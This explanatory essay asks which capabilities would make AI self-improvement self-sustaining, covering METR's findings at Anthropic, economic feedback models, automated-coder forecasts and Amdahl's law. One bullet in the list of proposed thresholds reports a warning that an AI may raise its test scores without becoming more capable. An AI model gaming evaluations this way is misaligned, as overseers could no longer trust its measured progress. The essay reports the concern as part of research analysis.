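# Which capabilities would make AI self-improvement self-sustaining

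## How AI research works and where AI now takes part in it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round of development. In this broad sense, the process need not be fully automated or speed up over time. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable models, already give part of their research work to AI. People disagree about which further ability would make the process self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no more people, chips or other outside inputs. The answer depends on what AI research consists of and which parts still need a person.

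### How companies build and improve a model

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. In pretraining, the first phase, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents, and each error shifts the numbers slightly. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A test or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Inference means running the trained model, whether to answer a customer or to write code for the AI company's own staff. All of this uses compute, which is processing time on specialised chips.

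A company can improve its next model by using more compute for training, or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. The second kind of gain is measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A method that reaches last year's level with a quarter of the compute therefore raises algorithmic efficiency fourfold. According to the policy writer Dean Ball's early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has credited individual laboratories with human researchers with roughly that gain each year. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's overall capability as its training compute multiplied by the "compute multipliers" that researchers have found.

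Finding a multiplier itself takes computing power, because researchers must try out their ideas. The computing power used for these trial runs, as opposed to final training runs or serving users, is called experiment compute. A laboratory that runs short of it cannot test its ideas, however many researchers it employs.

### One improvement, from idea to finished model

Most ideas in AI research are modest. A researcher might suspect, for example, that a model would learn more from the same documents if it saw the difficult ones late in pretraining instead of in random order. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* that the field advances mainly when researchers enlarge some part of a working system, see what breaks and fix it. Larger inventions, such as the mixture-of-experts design that activates only part of a network for each input, are rare. AI can generate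 and test many variations on a known idea, but people choose the direction. When OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, in September 2026, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", it added that "people still set our research priorities".

The researcher next needs code that rates each document for difficulty and feeds the documents to the model in the new order. AI has changed this step most visibly. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude now writes most of the company's code, and engineers direct and review its work.

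Researchers test such an idea on small models before trying it on a full-size one. They train pairs of models that differ only in the order of the documents, perhaps at several sizes and from several random starting points, and compare them. Much of the routine work (cleaning the data, launching the runs, reading the results) takes a person a few hours at a time, and Clark considers work of that length within reach of present systems. People still decide which tests get compute. Ball describes dividing compute among research directions as a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, and in Hyperdimensional he judges it much harder to automate than coding.

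Some problems with the experiment are easy to notice, such as a crashed run. It is harder to notice that the difficulty rating favours documents resembling the test questions, which makes the new order look better than it is. According to Clark, engineers increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code. In early 2026, Ball still saw problems with reliability and quality when models had to carry an experiment through several days, and a person has to monitor the run over periods like that.

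Once the fault is repaired, the model trained in the new order performs slightly better. That may be luck, or it may be because the new code dropped some bad documents, rather than because of the order. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, lists analysis and experiment design among the jobs for which Anthropic uses AI, in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026). But human researchers remain in control of the process and use the models largely as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which summarises an investigation by METR. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal research.

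Ideas that work in small trials move on to larger ones, where many fail. A gain in a small model can disappear in a large one, and spreading a run over more chips causes failures that don't occur in small runs. AI helps at this stage by rewriting kernels, the low-level code that maps operations such as matrix multiplication onto the hardware. Clark notes that this work suits AI unusually well because success is easy to verify. Managers and senior researchers still allocate the larger budgets.

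The final training run applies the changes that survived, including the document order and perhaps dozens of others, to the full-size model, first in pretraining and then in reinforcement learning. Repeating such a run after a mistake is expensive. Earlier models supply some of the training data. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts that at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck spoke of a loop in which one model helps generate training data for the next. But in November 2026 Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, relayed METR's conclusion that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

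Finally, staff test the new model on coding, mathematics and research tasks, and check it for dangerous abilities and behaviour. AI can run and grade many of these tests, while people decide what to test and whether to release the model. A model can write code and run trials for the next development cycle without being released. The Indian Express reports that the systems behind the recent speed-up at Anthropic are unreleased internal models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026.

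### Whether the loop has begun

Anthropic claims that the human role is shrinking at each step of building AI, according to Scientific American's coverage of the June essay. Whether that amounts to recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, and the company's own people seem to have used the term inconsistently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) credits to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. They write that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is "not inevitable", but that it could arrive before most institutions are ready. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His essay also urged companies to improve their models more slowly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic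 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Both statements can be true if Amodei was referring to the broad process and the June essay to its fully automated end point. Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* calls these weak and strong recursion. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for further railways. Strong recursion would require a technology to plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which, as far as Ball knows, has never happened. He writes in his personal newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the laboratories and almost none of strong recursion.

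The most detailed evidence since October 2026 comes from METR's investigation, published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The main public measurement is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is less certain than that interval suggests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes its researchers as saying that a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress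 within 12 months, but changed their minds about bottlenecks several times as new information came in.

Anthropic had already warned investors, in the filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met if overall progress is running, or the company expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already passed an early-warning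 threshold. McCandlish wrote more cautiously that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the published version "is missing too much", and Cotra herself asked for far more concrete evidence. Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that figure comes from interviews and informal polls, so it is weak support for any precise claim.

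Ball's objection goes further. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but laboratories have also enormously increased their inference compute, which runs all the AI engineers and analysts. If the speed-up depends on buying ever more AI labour, it still depends on an outside input. METR's result would then be good evidence that AI accelerates research, but it would do little to show that the acceleration can sustain itself.

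### The proposed thresholds

A laboratory that handed most of this work to AI could not be sure how much more progress it would make. Hyperdimensional illustrates this with Amodei's fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, which it loosely treats as 400%. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would bring 4,000% a year. If the human staff had already been finding most of what there was to find, the automated researchers might bring 800%, or only 480%. The outcome depends on what holds research back, and people who study the question give different answers. Some of the positions below date from 2025, when models were much worse at programming, but not all of the arguments depend on how well models coded then.

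- Coding and the rest of engineering may be enough for Clark, who expects even an uncreative AI to push itself forward, though more slowly.
- Ball stresses experimental work: a brilliant researcher with an army of automated juniors could test ideas on a scale now impossible.
- Reliability over long tasks was the gap that Transformer stressed in 2025, when models beat people for the first two hours of a research problem and then fell behind.
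- Research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments, is where Ball found that models "often fall down altogether".
- The ability to check its own work matters to a group of Chinese researchers, who warn in a preprint covered by UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* that an AI may raise its test scores without becoming more capable.
- Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a nonprofit, starts from AI that matches top human scientists, which a company could run in thousands or millions of copies.
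- A specialised AI researcher might come before general intelligence: Stephen McAleer, then at OpenAI, saw automated research improving while progress in chatbots was starting to top out.
- Compute is the limit for Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who doubts that automated research effort alone would drive enormous progress; Davidson calls this the strongest objection to his own scenario.
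- Data from the real world set the pace for Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, since a model cannot reason its way to facts that nobody has collected.
- Ball doubts that there will be any single moment to point to, and expects automation to arrive gradually and mostly behind closed doors.

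## What makes self-improvement self-sustaining

The proposed thresholds are hard to compare because "self-improving AI" can mean any of four things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them roughly as follows.

- *AI helps to improve AI.* This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, and Anthropic and OpenAI are already in this position.
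- *Full automation.* AI can do every research task at least as well as the human staff, at no greater cost. A company might still employ researchers at this stage, because of regulation or because it is slow to change.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration.* Progress keeps speeding up while all outside inputs stay fixed.
- *Growth to infinity in finite time.* Capability climbs so steeply that it would pass every finite level before some particular date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for this, while other writers use it for any very fast, accelerating progress.

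Full automation may not make progress keep accelerating, because it could bring a single large jump in speed, after which progress slows again. Progress could also accelerate while people still do part of the research, provided that the AI's part responds strongly enough to each improvement. And capability can grow at an accelerating rate yet remain finite at every date, as it would if its growth rate rose from 10% a month to 20%, then 30%, and so on.

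### Good's argument and its missing premise

The mathematician I. J. Good treated several of these as one in his classic 1965 argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument leaves a step unstated. The process has to repeat, so that the first machine builds a second, the second a third, and so on.

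Even with that step, the conclusion does not follow. Good's premises establish that the machine would be a better designer than any person, but after the first round each machine has to improve on a predecessor that has already made the easier improvements. Suppose the first machine adds 100 points to some measure of capability, the next adds 50, the next 25, and the gains keep halving at regular intervals forever. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 200 points.

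Good's argument needs a further premise about diminishing returns, namely that each gain in research ability speeds up the next gain by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. Whether this is true depends on the sizes of these two effects, so it does not follow from Good's definitions. Cunningham and colleagues also criticize Good for omitting this premise, and add that the loop may fail because of a bottleneck, an input that AI cannot replace.

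### Deriving the condition

Economists already had a model of research that contains both forces. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain why economies grow, and several recent papers apply it to AI. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. The rate at which A improves is then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the gain from more research effort. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce about 1.6 times as much. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

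Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed human staff, L is constant, so this rate falls as A rises. Progress made by people alone therefore slows unless the staff keeps growing. This fits the record of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

Now let AI do all the research. When each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research labour is proportional to algorithmic efficiency: L = K × A, where K is the compute available for running AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation and again dividing by A gives

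growth rate of A = δ × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since δ and K are constant, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which exponent is larger. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress speeds up without any more people or chips. If β is larger, progress slows down, even though AI does all the work and keeps getting better at it. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially. The ratio λ/β is the feedback strength of a fully automated laboratory, and it has to exceed one for progress to speed up.

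The substitution simplifies a good deal. Algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one, and the two need not fall together. The equation also leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it may overstate the feedback. In another respect it understates the feedback. Ord notes that the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but no cleverer, so he calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound on an intelligence explosion.

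In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a simple example to show how progress could either accelerate or fizzle out. A laboratory starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. In the case where progress fizzles out, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, then 6, then 18). One researcher takes 2 months to write the first set, two take 3 months to write the second, and four take 4.5 months to write the third. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

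In the case above the line, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before (2, then 3, then 4.5). Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce now grows faster than the difficulty, so the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. In Jones's terms, λ is 1 in both cases because every extra researcher is as productive as the first. β is about 1.58 in the fizzling case and 0.58 in the accelerating one, which gives feedback strengths of 0.63 and 1.71.

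### Who does the work, and how strong the loop is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized a different milestone, the crossover, after which a system's own actions, rather than other people's work on it, mainly drive its further improvement. The crossover is defined by who does the research, so we can infer little from it about whether the research is speeding up.

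In the fizzling case above, AI does all the research, so the laboratory is well past the crossover, but its progress still slows down. Progress can also accelerate by itself before the crossover. When AI does only part of the work, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises total research effort by less than 1%, and the feedback strength shrinks in proportion. Suppose people still do most of the research, so the increase is only 0.3%. If λ were four times β, the feedback strength would be 4 × 0.3, or 1.2, which is enough for progress to accelerate by itself.

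Besides the crossover, Bostrom considered how hard a system is to improve, which he called its recalcitrance. He did not claim that the crossover alone was enough. A forecast that AI will do most of the research by some date therefore needs a separate estimate of how fast the research is getting harder.

### The same condition in different notation

Several papers derive nearly the same condition in different ways. Eth and Davidson ask how many times AI software doubles in capacity each time cumulative research on it doubles. If the number is above one, progress accelerates once AI does the research. Apart from details of how research effort adds up, this number is λ/β.

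An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Cunningham and colleagues add up the elasticities for every route by which a higher A affects the rate of improvement in A, and require the total to exceed one. In the fully automated case the total is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β. Their version also covers laboratories where people and AI work together.

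Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number, like the average number of new infections caused by each case of a disease. It is the gain in later research productivity from better AI, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Only the part of the gain that survives testing and reaches the next system counts. If the whole gain counts and capability is defined as the logarithm of A, the reproduction number is again λ/β.

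The letter r means different things in these papers. Ord uses it for the exponent on A, Eth and Davidson use it for the number of software doublings, and Burtsev uses it for something unrelated. The first two definitions have the same threshold but give different values for the same laboratory.

| Source | Quantity that must exceed one | Fizzling case | Accelerating case | Meaning of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
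| Ord | 1 + λ − β | 0.42 | 1.42 | this quantity |
| Eth and Davidson | λ/β | 0.63 | 1.71 | this quantity |
| Cunningham and colleagues | total elasticity, 1 + λ − β | 0.42 | 1.42 | not used |
| Burtsev | reproduction number, λ/β | 0.63 | 1.71 | baseline research productivity, with no threshold |

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can observe a fully automated laboratory yet, so Eth and Davidson estimate the ratio from past human research. They rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with the number of researchers in a field. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4 software doublings per doubling of research, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability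 problems. A much rougher calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4.

Eth and Davidson then raise these figures. Improvements made after training, such as software that lets a model use tools, add to the gains from better training methods and might double the ratio. New abilities that do not show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess for the ratio is between 1 and 4. But all the data come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, and that growth may have produced many of the discoveries. To account for hardware staying fixed, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

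That range includes the threshold of one. The adjustments that produced the range rest on judgement, and they are larger than the gap between most of the measured values and one. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software-driven explosion after full automation is at least "decently likely", but say that nobody can be confident either way. The estimates support that caution better than they support a confident prediction either way.

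Progress could be fast even if the ratio were below one. If software capacity takes a month to double when full automation arrives, and each doubling of research produces 0.7 software doublings, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Capacity would still grow about thirtyfold in the first ten months, perhaps as fast as the best AI systems improve today with new hardware and rising budgets. With 3 software doublings per doubling of research, the intervals would shrink to 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. The ratio must eventually fall because there is some limit to what fixed hardware can do, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to be just above human level.

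### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this for the present, when people and AI share the work. They multiply three terms.

The first is the return to research, which corresponds to λ/β. If progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so the return is one. (On that figure, a fully automated laboratory whose AI researchers only became more numerous would sit exactly on the line between fizzling and accelerating.)

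The next term is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Based on the relation between training compute and ECI scores across many models, a 1% gain in efficiency is estimated to add about 0.065 points, and a tenfold gain about 15.

They know least about the remaining term, which is how much an extra ECI point raises research effort. They calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself, rather than estimating it directly. A 1% gain in efficiency must lead to enough extra research effort to replace that gain. With a return of one, the 0.065 ECI points must raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% for a whole point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

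For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it appears to be getting stronger.

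The conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from an estimate for pretraining alone. The same paper lists two estimates for the whole process of building a model, 3.5 times and 10 times a year. The table shows how the result changes if either estimate replaces the original figure and everything else stays the same. It also includes a twofold uplift, the top of the range that workers reported in a METR survey.

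| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per ECI point | Feedback strength with 4x uplift (about 9% per point) | Feedback strength with 2x uplift (about 4% per point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5x | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10x | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With tenfold progress and a fourfold uplift, the conclusion reverses. It reverses again if research effort has been growing more than about 3.7-fold a year instead of threefold. Such growth is quite possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

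Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. It also describes the productivity of staff, who are only one input to research. One estimate in their paper is that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a fourfold gain applied only to that third, total research effort would rise by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% per point, and the feedback strength would stay below one even with tenfold algorithmic progress. The comparison also mixes two models, since the uplift is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

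However, the 9% figure is an average over a year or more of progress, whereas the condition concerns the latest improvement. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent return would be about 17% per point, above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to rise, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Staff at Anthropic later reported a twelvefold productivity gain to METR, but this can't simply replace the fourfold figure because it refers to a more capable internal model. Spread over 16 points, a twelvefold gain would be almost exactly at the 15% threshold; over 25 points, it would be about 10% per point.

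The calibration is useful mainly for identifying what to measure. It is consistent with the loop at today's laboratories being well below the threshold or, under less likely but not absurd assumptions, slightly above it.

### Why fast progress does not settle it

Burtsev shows why watching how quickly AI improves cannot replace these estimates. When a laboratory makes a lucky discovery, it gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The discovery makes its AI a little better at research, but it also uses up one of the easier improvements. The lead grows over the following development cycles if the reproduction number is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

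Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up both effects. In Burtsev's basic model it leaves their ratio unchanged, so a rich laboratory can advance very quickly with a reproduction number below one. Fast progress is therefore not enough to show that the process amplifies itself. For example, the doubled rate that METR found at Anthropic could have come from a process that amplifies itself or from one that doesn't.

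Self-improvement can be self-sustaining without being fast. An improvement helps with research only after the laboratory has tested it, built it into a new model and started using that model. A small lead can therefore grow by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number in each full cycle, however much research takes place in the meantime. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a cycle of six months, the lead would take almost two years to double. The process would be amplifying itself during that time, but an observer would have trouble telling it from ordinary progress.

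Burtsev also shows that whether self-improvement sustains itself can depend on whether one considers a single laboratory or several together. Laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's models. Suppose that each of two similar laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself, and that each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. A measurement made inside a single company could miss a self-sustaining loop across the industry, because it would count other companies' improvements as outside inputs.

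These results come from a simplified model, and Burtsev presents his numerical scenarios as demonstrations rather than forecasts. He does not show that any laboratory has crossed the threshold of one. In his model, a laboratory that crosses it may fall back below it as ideas get harder to find, making the acceleration temporary.

### Why acceleration need not lead to infinity

In the equation derived from Jones, any feedback strength above one sends A to infinity by a definite date. In Eth and Davidson's accelerating example, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months. Few people expect this to happen literally, since some limit would intervene. The result also depends on another assumption, which Ord examines.

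The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real AI development happens in cycles. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements become.

For capability to reach infinity by a certain date, the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If successive cycles take 1 year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their length approaches zero but the total time still grows without limit. If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into two years, and even a fixed improvement per cycle would take capability to infinity. Ord therefore concludes that growth to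 infinity depends more on shortening the cycles than on making each improvement larger.

Suppose that in the accelerating example each cycle doubles efficiency, but no cycle can take less than a month. The first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, as before. After that every doubling takes a month, so growth becomes exponential. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about 11.6 months instead of 7.6, and efficiency no longer becomes infinite at 8 months. If later cycles each brought more than a doubling, growth would still accelerate, but efficiency would never become infinite.

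Eth and Davidson argued that the time needed to train new models would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. A laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for instance, it could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model more capable. Ord agrees that training could become much faster but thinks it very unlikely that the whole loop can get arbitrarily short. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, take only seconds, but they cover a small part of what makes a better AI researcher and would probably run out of improvements soon. Designing better pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to today's chip-making technology may take decades.

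He finds it plausible that AI research would grow exponentially at human speed, then accelerate, then grow exponentially at a faster machine speed, and finally level off. The middle period would already count as self-sustaining acceleration, so the disagreement with Eth and Davidson matters less for this question than it may appear to. Even a constant speed-up could be drastic. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress.

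Ord's result limits what a measured feedback strength can establish. A value above one shows that progress is accelerating by itself over the measured range. No measurement over a limited period can show whether progress would continue to infinity, because that depends on the whole later path, including how short the cycles can become.

The choice of measure matters too. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, could in principle become infinite if a system never made a mistake on the kinds of task in METR's test, however long they were. Such a system might still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas, and it might do nothing to shorten the next development cycle.

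## Superhuman coding

Many forecasts of self-sustaining progress start from coding, because forecasters have defined its full automation precisely enough to predict a date for it. Whether those dates matter depends on how much research tasks other than coding would still slow progress.

### From the superhuman coder to the automated coder

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a "superhuman coder" arrives in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as an AI that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers could run 6,000 agents, each doing in one working day what would take its best engineer six weeks. The tasks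 include implementing experiments in any researcher's field, but not thinking of experiments or choosing which to run. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first such system would also have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they don't require it.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this milestone with the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts an AI as an automated coder if the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Taken literally, this test is easier than the one it replaced, because an AI that did every kind of coding slightly better than the unaided staff would pass, even if people could still improve the result. In practice the project expects a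 much larger gain by the time an AI passes, and its model's median is a 32-fold increase in coding speed.

### Forecasts

The main published medians from the project's Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and from Lifland's earlier collaborators, have moved in both directions.

| Published | Milestone | Median forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, three professional forecasters 2033 |
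| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |

The uncertainty around each median is large. Lifland's 80% interval in April 2025 ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor, mostly because the forecasters became less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. They also found that a bug in the old code had exaggerated those early speed-ups, and that this alone had moved the model's median by about nine months.

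The forecasts became shorter again in April 2026, partly because new models kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. The forecasts depend even more on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier as tasks get longer. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that one parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

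*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the automated coder milestone using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's simple version assumes that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, so the milestone would arrive around May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. If uplift in August 2026 was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same five-month trend would take until 2030.

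These dates are less sensitive to the assumptions than the ones based on time horizons. Extrapolating company revenue gave a similar answer, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. However, the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. Overall, their August forecasts predicted slightly earlier dates than their April ones. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

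After METR published its findings about Anthropic in November, the project shortened its forecasts again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagrees with the project and puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%. This implies that the project puts it at 50% or higher, and such an AI would have to be able to do the coding. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that work inside companies is much messier than the tests behind such forecasts. By his reading of OpenAI's data, the length of real internal tasks that AI could complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. That is a serious problem for dates based on time horizons, but less so for dates based on uplift.

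### How faster coding might close the loop

The argument for coding as the decisive threshold is that research is mostly implementation, so an AI that implements ideas faster lets a company run more experiments, which speeds up progress and leads to a better AI coder. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its June essay, which shares Clark's view that progress is mostly incremental. The company argues that even if Claude never acquired good research taste, each researcher could direct far more work than before, which would still imply "compounding acceleration".

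It is hard to say whether research is mostly implementation, because the answer depends on whether one counts staff hours or elapsed time. Writing and fixing code can fill most of a researcher's day even when waiting for training runs takes up more of the project's total time. Research also involves much work outside the cycle of designing, running and analysing experiments, from cleaning data to testing for safety. In 2025 Steve Newman, a writer on AI who has not worked at an AI company, looked for a public inventory of these activities and found none that was complete, so any figure for coding's share is a guess.

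More code leads to more experiments only while there is compute to run them. The AI Futures Project expects further coding automation to matter less and less once this compute becomes the bottleneck. Good engineering can ease the shortage, because faster code allows more experiments on the same chips and correct code means fewer wasted runs. But these savings have a limit, and choosing better experiments requires research taste.

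Running more experiments speeds up progress, but doubling their number should, on average, less than double the progress. Researchers usually try the ideas they consider most promising first, so easier coding mainly adds experiments that previously seemed not worth the effort, though some of these will turn out to be valuable.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a process becomes faster. If coding takes up a share p of the research cycle and becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes

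1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a cycle lasts ten working days, four of them spent on coding. If coding becomes 30 times as fast, those four days shrink to about an hour, but the other six remain. The cycle speeds up only 1.6 times. The table shows the result for other shares, which are illustrations rather than measurements.

| Coding's share of the cycle | Coding 4 times as fast | Coding 30 times as fast | Instant coding |
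|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.25x |
| 40% | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.7x |
| 60% | 1.8x | 2.4x | 2.5x |
| 80% | 2.5x | 4.4x | 5x |

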